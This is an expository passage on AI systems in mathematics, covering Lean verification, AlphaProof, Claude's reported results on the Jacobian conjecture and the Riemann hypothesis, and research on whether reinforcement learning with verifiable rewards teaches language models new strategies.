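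Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians later adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can use. This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) : ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, rfl⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, rfl⟩ := hb
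  exact ⟨m + n, by ring⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem. If a is twice some number m, and b is twice some number n, then a + b is twice some number k. The other three lines prove it. Two of them replace a with 2m and b with 2n, and the last gives m + n as the value of k and uses a built-in routine called `ring` to do the algebra. These instructions are called tactics. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or shows what remains to be proved.

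Lean translates tactics into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Only the kernel has to be right, because it rejects any faulty chain the larger program produces. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

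The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, which may differ from the statement its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0 because there are no negative numbers, so (a − b) + b does not always equal a. Overlooking a detail like this could make the Lean version of an open problem very easy to solve for a reason unrelated to the original problem.

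On 12 November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean itself. Software can answer the second and third, but judging whether the statement is the right one takes a person who knows the subject.

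### AlphaProof: Lean inside the search

In July 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program, both from Google DeepMind, scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That was enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The *Nature* paper on the result, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues; November 2025 according to Lean's project timeline), describes a version of AlphaZero's method in which a position is a list of things still to be proved and a move is a tactic.

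AlphaProof started from human work. Its network first trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib's proofs.

To go further, AlphaProof needed more problems to practise on, and people had written relatively few in Lean. A language model therefore translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem and Lean could still check the proof correctly. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from its successes.

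AlphaProof's search resembles AlphaZero's, except in how it handles tactics that split a goal into several parts. All the parts need proof, whereas a chess player needs only one good move. Proof by induction, for instance, requires proving a first case and a step from each case to the next. AlphaProof scores such a split by its hardest part. If the network estimates that one part will take three more tactics and the other twelve, proving the easier part brings the search little closer to a complete proof.

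Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately and detects when part of a proof is complete. AlphaProof chooses among the valid tactics using its network's estimate of how many steps remain, which the network learned to make from proofs Lean accepted.

The network needed more training for the hardest problems. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, simpler versions and related claims. AlphaProof trained on the variants it could solve, with Lean checking its proofs, and gradually became able to solve others and sometimes the target too. Unlike TTT-Discover, it could not practise on the target itself, because every attempt short of a proof fails equally. This is a narrow form of easy-to-hard transfer, since all the practice problems are related to a single target.

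The sixth problem of the 2024 contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved, shows what this method could find. It concerns functions f on the fractions for which, whatever x and y are, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take. The obvious examples, such as f(x) = x, always give 0, which suggests that the answer is one. AlphaProof used the function

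f(x) = −x + 2⌈x⌉

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. For r = 1/2, f(r) is 3/2 and f(−r) is 1/2, so the sum is 2. For r = 1 the sum is 0. The answer is therefore at least two, and AlphaProof proved that it is exactly two.

Rounding up is familiar, but using it here takes some ingenuity. AlphaProof also had advantages over the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the program took up to three days on a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

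### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported testing AlphaProof Nexus on open problems, which, unlike Olympiad problems, have no known solutions. It solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (about 2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers (about 9%).

Low success rates like these are tolerable when the checker is exact. If a system produced 353 plausible proofs written in prose and only nine were right, experts would have to read them all. With Lean, they can ignore the failures and focus on checking whether the nine formal statements match what Erdős meant.

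Google DeepMind compared four agents, meaning language models that can run tools and act on the results. The simplest agent writes a proof, runs Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. It could also prove all nine Erdős problems, although at greater cost on the hardest ones. Many of the specialized components around AlphaProof may therefore matter less once the language model is strong enough. The comparison covers only problems already known to be within reach, so it is weaker evidence about which agent would solve the most new problems.

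Lean guides these agents less closely than it guided AlphaProof. The language model can plan a whole argument in ordinary mathematical language, and Lean identifies where the argument fails. These errors still affect what the model tries next, so Lean helps shape the proof as well as certify it.

### A counterexample anyone can check

Some discoveries need neither Lean nor a long proof. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's language model Claude produced a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture.

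The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send points to other points. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points land in the same place, and another polynomial map reverses the first. This is clear in one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

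Claude's map takes (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At (−1, 3/2, 13/2), xy has the same value, so P is again −1/4. Every term of Q and R changes sign, so both are still 0. The map therefore sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

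It remains to show that the determinant is constant. At the origin it is −2. Multiplying x by any nonzero number λ while dividing y by λ and z by λ² multiplies P, Q and R by λ⁻², λ⁻¹ and λ, and these factors cancel in the determinant, so it is enough to check points with x = 1. There the determinant is a polynomial in y and z, and expanding it leaves only −2.

A little algebra also explains why the map works. Suppose it sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), with x not zero, and let v = y + 1/x. Then v solves the cubic equation

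cv³ − 2v² + bv − 2a = 0

and 2/x is the slope of the cubic at v. Each root where the slope is not zero gives back one starting point. A cubic usually has three roots, so the map usually sends three points to the same place. For (−1/4, 0, 0), c is zero and the equation reduces to v² = 1/4. Its roots, 1/2 and −1/2, give the two points with x = −1 and x = 1. The third point has x = 0.

The map is quick to check, but blind guessing would never have found it. Three polynomials of this degree in three variables have 360 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² combinations. A search that required the scaling symmetry from the start would have only 26 coefficients to choose. The formula is consistent with such a search, but also with one that began with cubic equations, and checking the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

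### Counting the zeros of the zeta function

A result from August 2026 comes with a much fuller record of the search. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where the function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Mathematicians who could not prove this tried to prove that at least a certain share of them do, and by 2026 they had reached 41.6%.

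Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. Over a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and reviewed one another's arguments. They raised the bound from 41.6% to 67.2% but did not prove the hypothesis.

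The copies of Claude guided this search with one another's criticism and thousands of numerical tests against known zeros, rather than with Lean. Such tests can expose a false formula, but they can't show how a zero off the critical line would behave, because all the zeros anyone has computed lie on it. The important reasoning therefore had to come from proof. Claude later worked with another employee to write that proof in Lean, while two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the argument.

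Most of the ideas came from earlier papers. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery developed methods for studying how the zeros are spaced, but he assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed how to use these methods without that assumption. Claude combined this work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

The link between them is an inequality about the rank of a quadratic form, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the form is not zero. In the textbook version, the squared sum of a list of numbers, divided by the sum of their squares, is at most the count of non-zero numbers in the list. For 3, 1 and 0, the ratio is 16/10, so at least two of the numbers are non-zero. An inequality of this type, applied to suitable sums over zeros of the zeta function, gives a minimum count from two averages.

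Anthropic says the unusual step was to treat the whole space at once, including the parts that come from zeros off the line. The size of the bound is less surprising, because Montgomery's methods had since the 1970s given almost the same figure, about 67.25%, for a related quantity, the share of zeros that occur only once if the hypothesis is true. In Boden's terms, this is a strong example of combinational creativity, since the earlier papers were available to every specialist.

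Human input during the search was mainly encouragement such as "keep going". That may have mattered, because Claude was sceptical that it could make progress and might have stopped after the first 650 ideas. Before writing up the result, Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published it.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to one.

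### OpenAI's results and their verification

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote the result fully in Lean. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* puts the reported cost at $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel.

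The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted related results on the same day, from a project that built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Both groups used Lean. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

In October OpenAI released further results in a collection of manuscripts. *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* (Mehta) counts 719 of them. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026), many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

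One of the results extends the region in which the zeta function is known to have no zeros. Such results are steps towards a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and limits how far a nontrivial zero can be from the critical line.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A large part of number theory depends on the hypothesis because it limits how irregular the primes can be. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10¹², and a standard smooth formula overestimates this count by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count. For 10¹², that square root is a million.

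Alpöge described the work in a four-page note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced an AI-assisted result on what he calls the Stepanov determinant, to 16 November. So the search took about six weeks and started from that result.

The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points by building a polynomial that vanishes at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting a zero m times if the polynomial vanishes there m times over. If it vanishes m times over at each of N points, then N is at most D/m, so for a given D, a larger m gives a stronger bound. With D = 1,000 and m = 50, for example, there can be at most 20 points.

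Mathematicians differentiate a polynomial to check that it vanishes several times at a point. Whole numbers have no derivative, so they could not copy Stepanov's proof directly. Alpöge writes that he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a toy problem, and that he led Claude to the right setting for a similar argument about primes. In that setting, a chain of theta lifts takes the place of repeated zeros. A theta lift is a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another.

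Claude then suggested making the chain √X lifts long for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge says this was one of dozens of such moments, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length. In his note, he writes that the toy problem "led us" to the chain, so it is less clear who had that idea. He adds in a footnote that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The division of credit rests on the memory of one person, an employee of the company that makes Claude, who does not yet fully understand the proof. It is still informative, because he had some reason to claim more for himself but gave Claude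 the larger share of the last stage.

He was also unusually well prepared. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating from Harvard he said his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Sumner's experiment in August shows that Claude could make progress with almost no mathematical guidance, but in November a number theorist chose the direction.

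### Certifying 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as a Lean library of about 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. They went through Buzzard's four questions.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no true value at 1, but functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so the statement excludes that point. Experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed the definition before any proof existed.

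Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof file. Volunteers then wrote a short file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. This comparison guards against a library that redefines "zeta" or "zero" somewhere in its millions of lines.

Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. Another, nanoda, took 28 minutes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who ran his own checks, put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero".

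The number of lines in a formal proof is a poor guide to its depth. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematics was Andrew Wiles's, and the new part was the machine checking. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that the proof has about 13 million lines, while Wiles's paper has 129 pages. Much of the difference is background that Wiles could cite but that had to be formalized in Lean.

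The same is true of the Riemann proof. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge admitting that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

### Making the proof shorter

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Outsiders had tried deleting code that the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8%, and their version never compiled. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across file boundaries, then put it back into compact form. Some parts needed new arguments.

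Lean was useful in a different way here than in the original discovery. Once a correct proof exists, a system can try any change to it, reject the versions that Lean does not accept, and score the rest by length. The flip-graph programs shortened matrix multiplication schemes in much the same way, although their rewriting rules guaranteed correctness, so their changes did not need checking as Sernau's did.

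Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has outlined the proof's main argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the argument links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. A central idea is to build objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. A whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must be zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰, so a bound below 2¹⁰⁰ forces it to be zero, or rules it out if it is known to be nonzero. Stepanov's proof uses repeated zeros in place of divisibility and degree in place of size.

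Rubinstein's longer draft, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that several of the draft's intermediate results still lacked proofs that people can readily follow. Two other expositions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems wrote much of both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

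On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three theorems from the literature as axioms, and somebody still has to check that the code states them correctly.

### How new the ideas are

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If Rubinstein's outline is right, the proof is closer to the second. Elliptic curves, theta functions and Stepanov's method are all well known, and mathematicians have wanted for decades to adapt Stepanov's method to whole numbers. The new part appears to be the chain of lifts that makes this possible.

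Jon Keating, an Oxford mathematician who has studied the zeta function for many years, recognised familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof but saw different ones in Alpöge and Claude's. His view is useful evidence because a specialist is more likely than a program to notice a borrowed argument, but it is an early judgement on a proof that nobody has read in full.

As with AlphaEvolve, the training data may have supplied some of the ideas. The language models behind the 2026 results were trained on a huge amount of human mathematics, probably including many of the papers their proofs rely on. A connection that surprises number theorists might come from a remark in an obscure thesis.

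Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. It would accept the same file whether Claude found the central idea, Alpöge suggested it, or one of them had read it somewhere. Tracing the ideas requires transcripts, searches of earlier work, and experts who know the field. Anthropic published detailed transcripts for the zeta-zero result, so outsiders can trace that discovery much better than the Riemann proof.

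It is also hard to say how much automatic checking contributed indirectly. Developers train many language models by rewarding answers that a program can check, and this may have made Claude much better at this kind of work. The next section covers whether such training gives a model new abilities or mainly brings out existing ones.

### Proof without understanding

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that a proof has to give understanding. By that standard, a certified file nobody can follow would not be enough.

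How much their objection matters depends on what a proof is for. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form, which Alpöge's library also proves. Those theorems became unconditional once the hypothesis was certified, whether or not anyone can explain why it is true. But an explanation is most of what a mathematician hoping for new methods wanted from the proof. The Kepler conjecture raised a milder version of this problem, because people had devised the argument that the machine checked.

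In a lecture on 9 October, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to other ends, and that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports the lecture and other academics' concerns. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science said that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi asked whether ordinary academics would have access to comparable systems.

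The strongest reply is that understanding can come later. The original library was effectively unreadable, but within ten days there was a version about 230 times shorter and an outline in 15 steps. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports that Alpöge expects a much simpler framework and thinks difficult steps may be a sign that mathematicians don't yet have the right definitions.

But the people writing these explanations rely heavily on the same kinds of AI system, and human experts still have to judge whether an explanation is clear and faithful to the proof, because Lean does not check this. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

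## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: new strategies or likelier old ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems and rewards the attempts that an automatic checker accepts. It is a form of search that stores its results in the model's parameters instead of in a database of past solutions. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

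Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model new methods or only makes it more likely to give solutions it could already have produced. If the second view is right, RLVR is a poor source of strategies that nobody has demonstrated, however good the checker is.

### Learning from a group of attempts

In a typical training step, the model makes between 8 and 64 attempts at each problem. The checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each program against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt i:

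Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. The update raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative advantage.

Suppose one attempt in 16 is correct. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If eight of the 16 are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model.

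If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, however close some attempts came. The same happens when all 16 succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem.

If a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. RLVR therefore works best on problems the model already sometimes solves.

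### Counting solutions with pass@k

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning gave a model new abilities by comparing it with the base model, which is the same model before that training. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a high pass@1 is usually right, but a high pass@1000 means only that the model can find the answer if something else picks out the correct attempts.

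Making exactly k attempts and checking whether one succeeds gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only wrong attempts. With 10 attempts, two of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of these contain no correct attempt. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

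Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts but B in only 0.01%, because it has learned to start every problem in the way that suits A.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
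| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The trained model is the better choice for getting a single answer, while the base model is better for a search that makes 128 attempts and has an exact checker. With 100,000 attempts per problem the difference disappears, so any claim about what a model "can" solve depends on the number of attempts allowed.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

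Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison on real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a Llama model with 8 billion, and versions of these models that other researchers had trained with RLVR. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with pictures. The largest k was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

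The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. DAPO-32B, a trained model that is strong on the American mathematics competition AIME, also eventually fell behind its base model.

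The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
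| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, pass@1 almost tripled, while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by about 43. Most of that improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model mainly got better at its training problems.

Yue and colleagues listed which of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 a trained model and its base model could solve at all. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

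Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. They attribute this to the size of the space a language model searches. Random text almost never solves a problem, so RLVR has to start from a model that already writes sensible mathematics, and it learns mostly from the kinds of attempts that model tends to write. Unusual attempts are likely to fail, and training then makes them even less likely.

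The trained models also gave less varied answers. When the researchers raised the randomness of one model's output to match that of its base model, the trained model did slightly better at large k but still worse than the base model. Sampling 32 attempts per problem in training instead of eight also helped a little.

Their tables contain exceptions. They trained the same model with six different algorithms, and on an easier benchmark of 500 problems, all six versions beat the base model at k = 256, by one to six problems. One algorithm also came out slightly ahead on both sets of competition problems. These margins are tiny, but they make "no expansion" a better description of early training than "shrinkage", since the clear losses came later.

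### Lucky guesses and rare steps

When k is large, lucky guesses can inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would get any given problem right about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Guessing doesn't explain their result. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six AIME problems, and the trained model for four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by luck.

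Their evidence that RLVR creates no new reasoning paths is weaker. They used perplexity to measure how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, and found them about as predictable as the solutions the base model tends to write. But they tested only two problems, and perplexity averages over every word. A new strategy may consist of one unexpected step followed by routine algebra, which would barely change that average. Suppose a 1,000-word solution depends on one word that the base model would write once in a million tries. That word raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never find the solution.

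The researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It beat its base model at every k, though it learned its strategies from those solutions rather than finding them itself. Small models can evidently learn to solve more problems than their base versions do, so the limit in these experiments seems to lie in what RLVR finds.

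The choice of k can also make RLVR look better than it is. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models kept a clear lead over their base versions as k increased, and suggests that training taught one of them new reasoning patterns. But k went only up to 16, and many of the base models in Yue's study caught up only at higher values.

### DELTA: from no successes to 100%

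*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses problems on which the starting model had no measurable success. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes a family of puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the player writes a program that accepts or rejects robots based on the colours on their tape. For example, the program might have to accept any robot whose tape contains green, green, red, blue, blue in that order. The researchers invented the programming language and the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data.

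The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 100 test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, did not improve the model because every attempt scored zero.

The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Partial credit may not have been enough because a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests where acceptance is the right answer.

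But it was enough to get the model started. Each training step involved 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program about every 13 steps. When the researchers switched back to the strict reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly improved. By the end, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. Researchers call a sudden jump after a long plateau "grokking".

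This is good evidence that RLVR can do more than make frequent solutions more frequent. It is less clear whether the model learned a new strategy. A program for these puzzles has to remember how much of the pattern it has seen. This is a textbook technique in computer science, and Qwen's training data presumably includes many explanations of it. The model may have learned to express a known idea in a strange language. That is still an ability it lacked before, since 128 attempts per puzzle had never produced a working program.

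The method also has limits. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Sun and colleagues tried replacing the partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. After some basic exercises, the model trained on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. It reached near-complete success on the target after practising on puzzles about repeating patterns of colours, but not after practising on puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits. The useful puzzles shared the target's structure, and difficulty alone did not predict which would help. AlphaProof's training on variants of a single Olympiad problem relied on the same kind of similarity.

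The paper also mentions ProRL, a project on prolonged RLVR, as evidence for the optimistic view. ProRL reportedly expanded what a model could solve, again on tasks where the base model did badly and had a lot of room to improve, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters.

### OMEGA: harder problems, combinations and new strategies

Several of the same researchers had earlier built OMEGA, the benchmark with the quintic equation that began the discussion of new strategies. It is the most direct test of easy-to-hard transfer here because a model trains on easy problems and is then tested separately on harder versions, combinations of two skills, and problems that need a new approach.

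OMEGA generates its problems from 40 templates, and a program calculates the answers. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on the two easiest levels of a given problem type. They tested it on 100 new problems of the same type and level, and on 100 that were one level harder. The tests of combinations and new strategies had 20 to 50 problems each.

One pair of problems concerns the rank of a matrix, which is the number of rows left after discarding, one at a time, any row that can be built from those remaining. In training, the model gets small numerical matrices and can find the rank by elimination, subtracting multiples of one row from another until no more rows can be reduced to zeros. For example, if the rows are (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (0, 1, 5), subtracting twice the first row from the second reduces the second to zeros and leaves two nonzero rows, so the rank is 2.

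In the test problem, the entry in row i and column j of an n×n matrix is 1 if i + j is even and 0 if it is odd. Elimination requires a specific n and would take a long time if n were large. But the odd-numbered rows are all 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the even-numbered rows are all 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. There are only two different rows, so the rank is 2 for any n above 1.

After training, accuracy was 56 percentage points higher on ordinary matrices but 30 points lower on patterned ones, apparently because practice at elimination made the model less likely to look for a pattern. The drop's exact size is uncertain because it amounts to 6 to 15 problems in a test set of 20 to 50.

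Gains on harder versions of a familiar problem varied widely. On logic puzzles, the model gained 61 points at the level it had practised and 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the practised level but only 8 at the next. In finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy one level above the practised one rose only from 6% to 10%. Training on the four easiest levels left accuracy at the fifth unchanged at 3%, although the same method works for long numbers and short ones.

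For combinations, the model trained on two skills separately and then faced a problem that needed both. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The combined problem asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Training on the separate skills did not improve results on this kind of problem. The largest gain was on problems that combined rotating polygons with counting patterns in strings of letters, where accuracy rose from 5% to 20%. When the researchers replaced both practice skills with unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 2%.

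Some of the tests of new strategies, on which most scores stayed near zero, can be solved without a new strategy. One asks for the number of paths across a 10×10 grid, moving only right or up, when a wall blocks every square in the third column except the top one. The quick solution is to notice that every path must climb to the top row before it reaches the wall, which leaves 10 choices. Counting the routes to each square takes longer but also works. A correct answer therefore would not prove that the model had a new idea, and a wrong one might come from carelessness.

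DELTA includes similar tests in programming. It trained a model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes, using 1,000 basic problems for each of six skills.

| Type of test | OMEGA (mathematics) | DELTA (bouncing balls) |
|---|---|---|
| Same type and level | +61 points in logic, +31 in geometry | 70–85% |
| Harder versions | +53 points in logic, +8 in geometry | 50–75% one level up, under 10% on the hardest |
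| Combined skills | No gain to +15 points | 60–70%, from near zero |
| New strategies | Near zero in most tests, −30 points on matrices | Near zero |

The two studies agree about new strategies but not about combinations. Sun and colleagues think programs are easier to combine because a model can write one piece of code for gravity and another for a moving box, then join them. Solving the polynomial problem requires merging the two skills into a single argument. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models and different amounts of training data, so the type of task may explain only part of the difference in their results.

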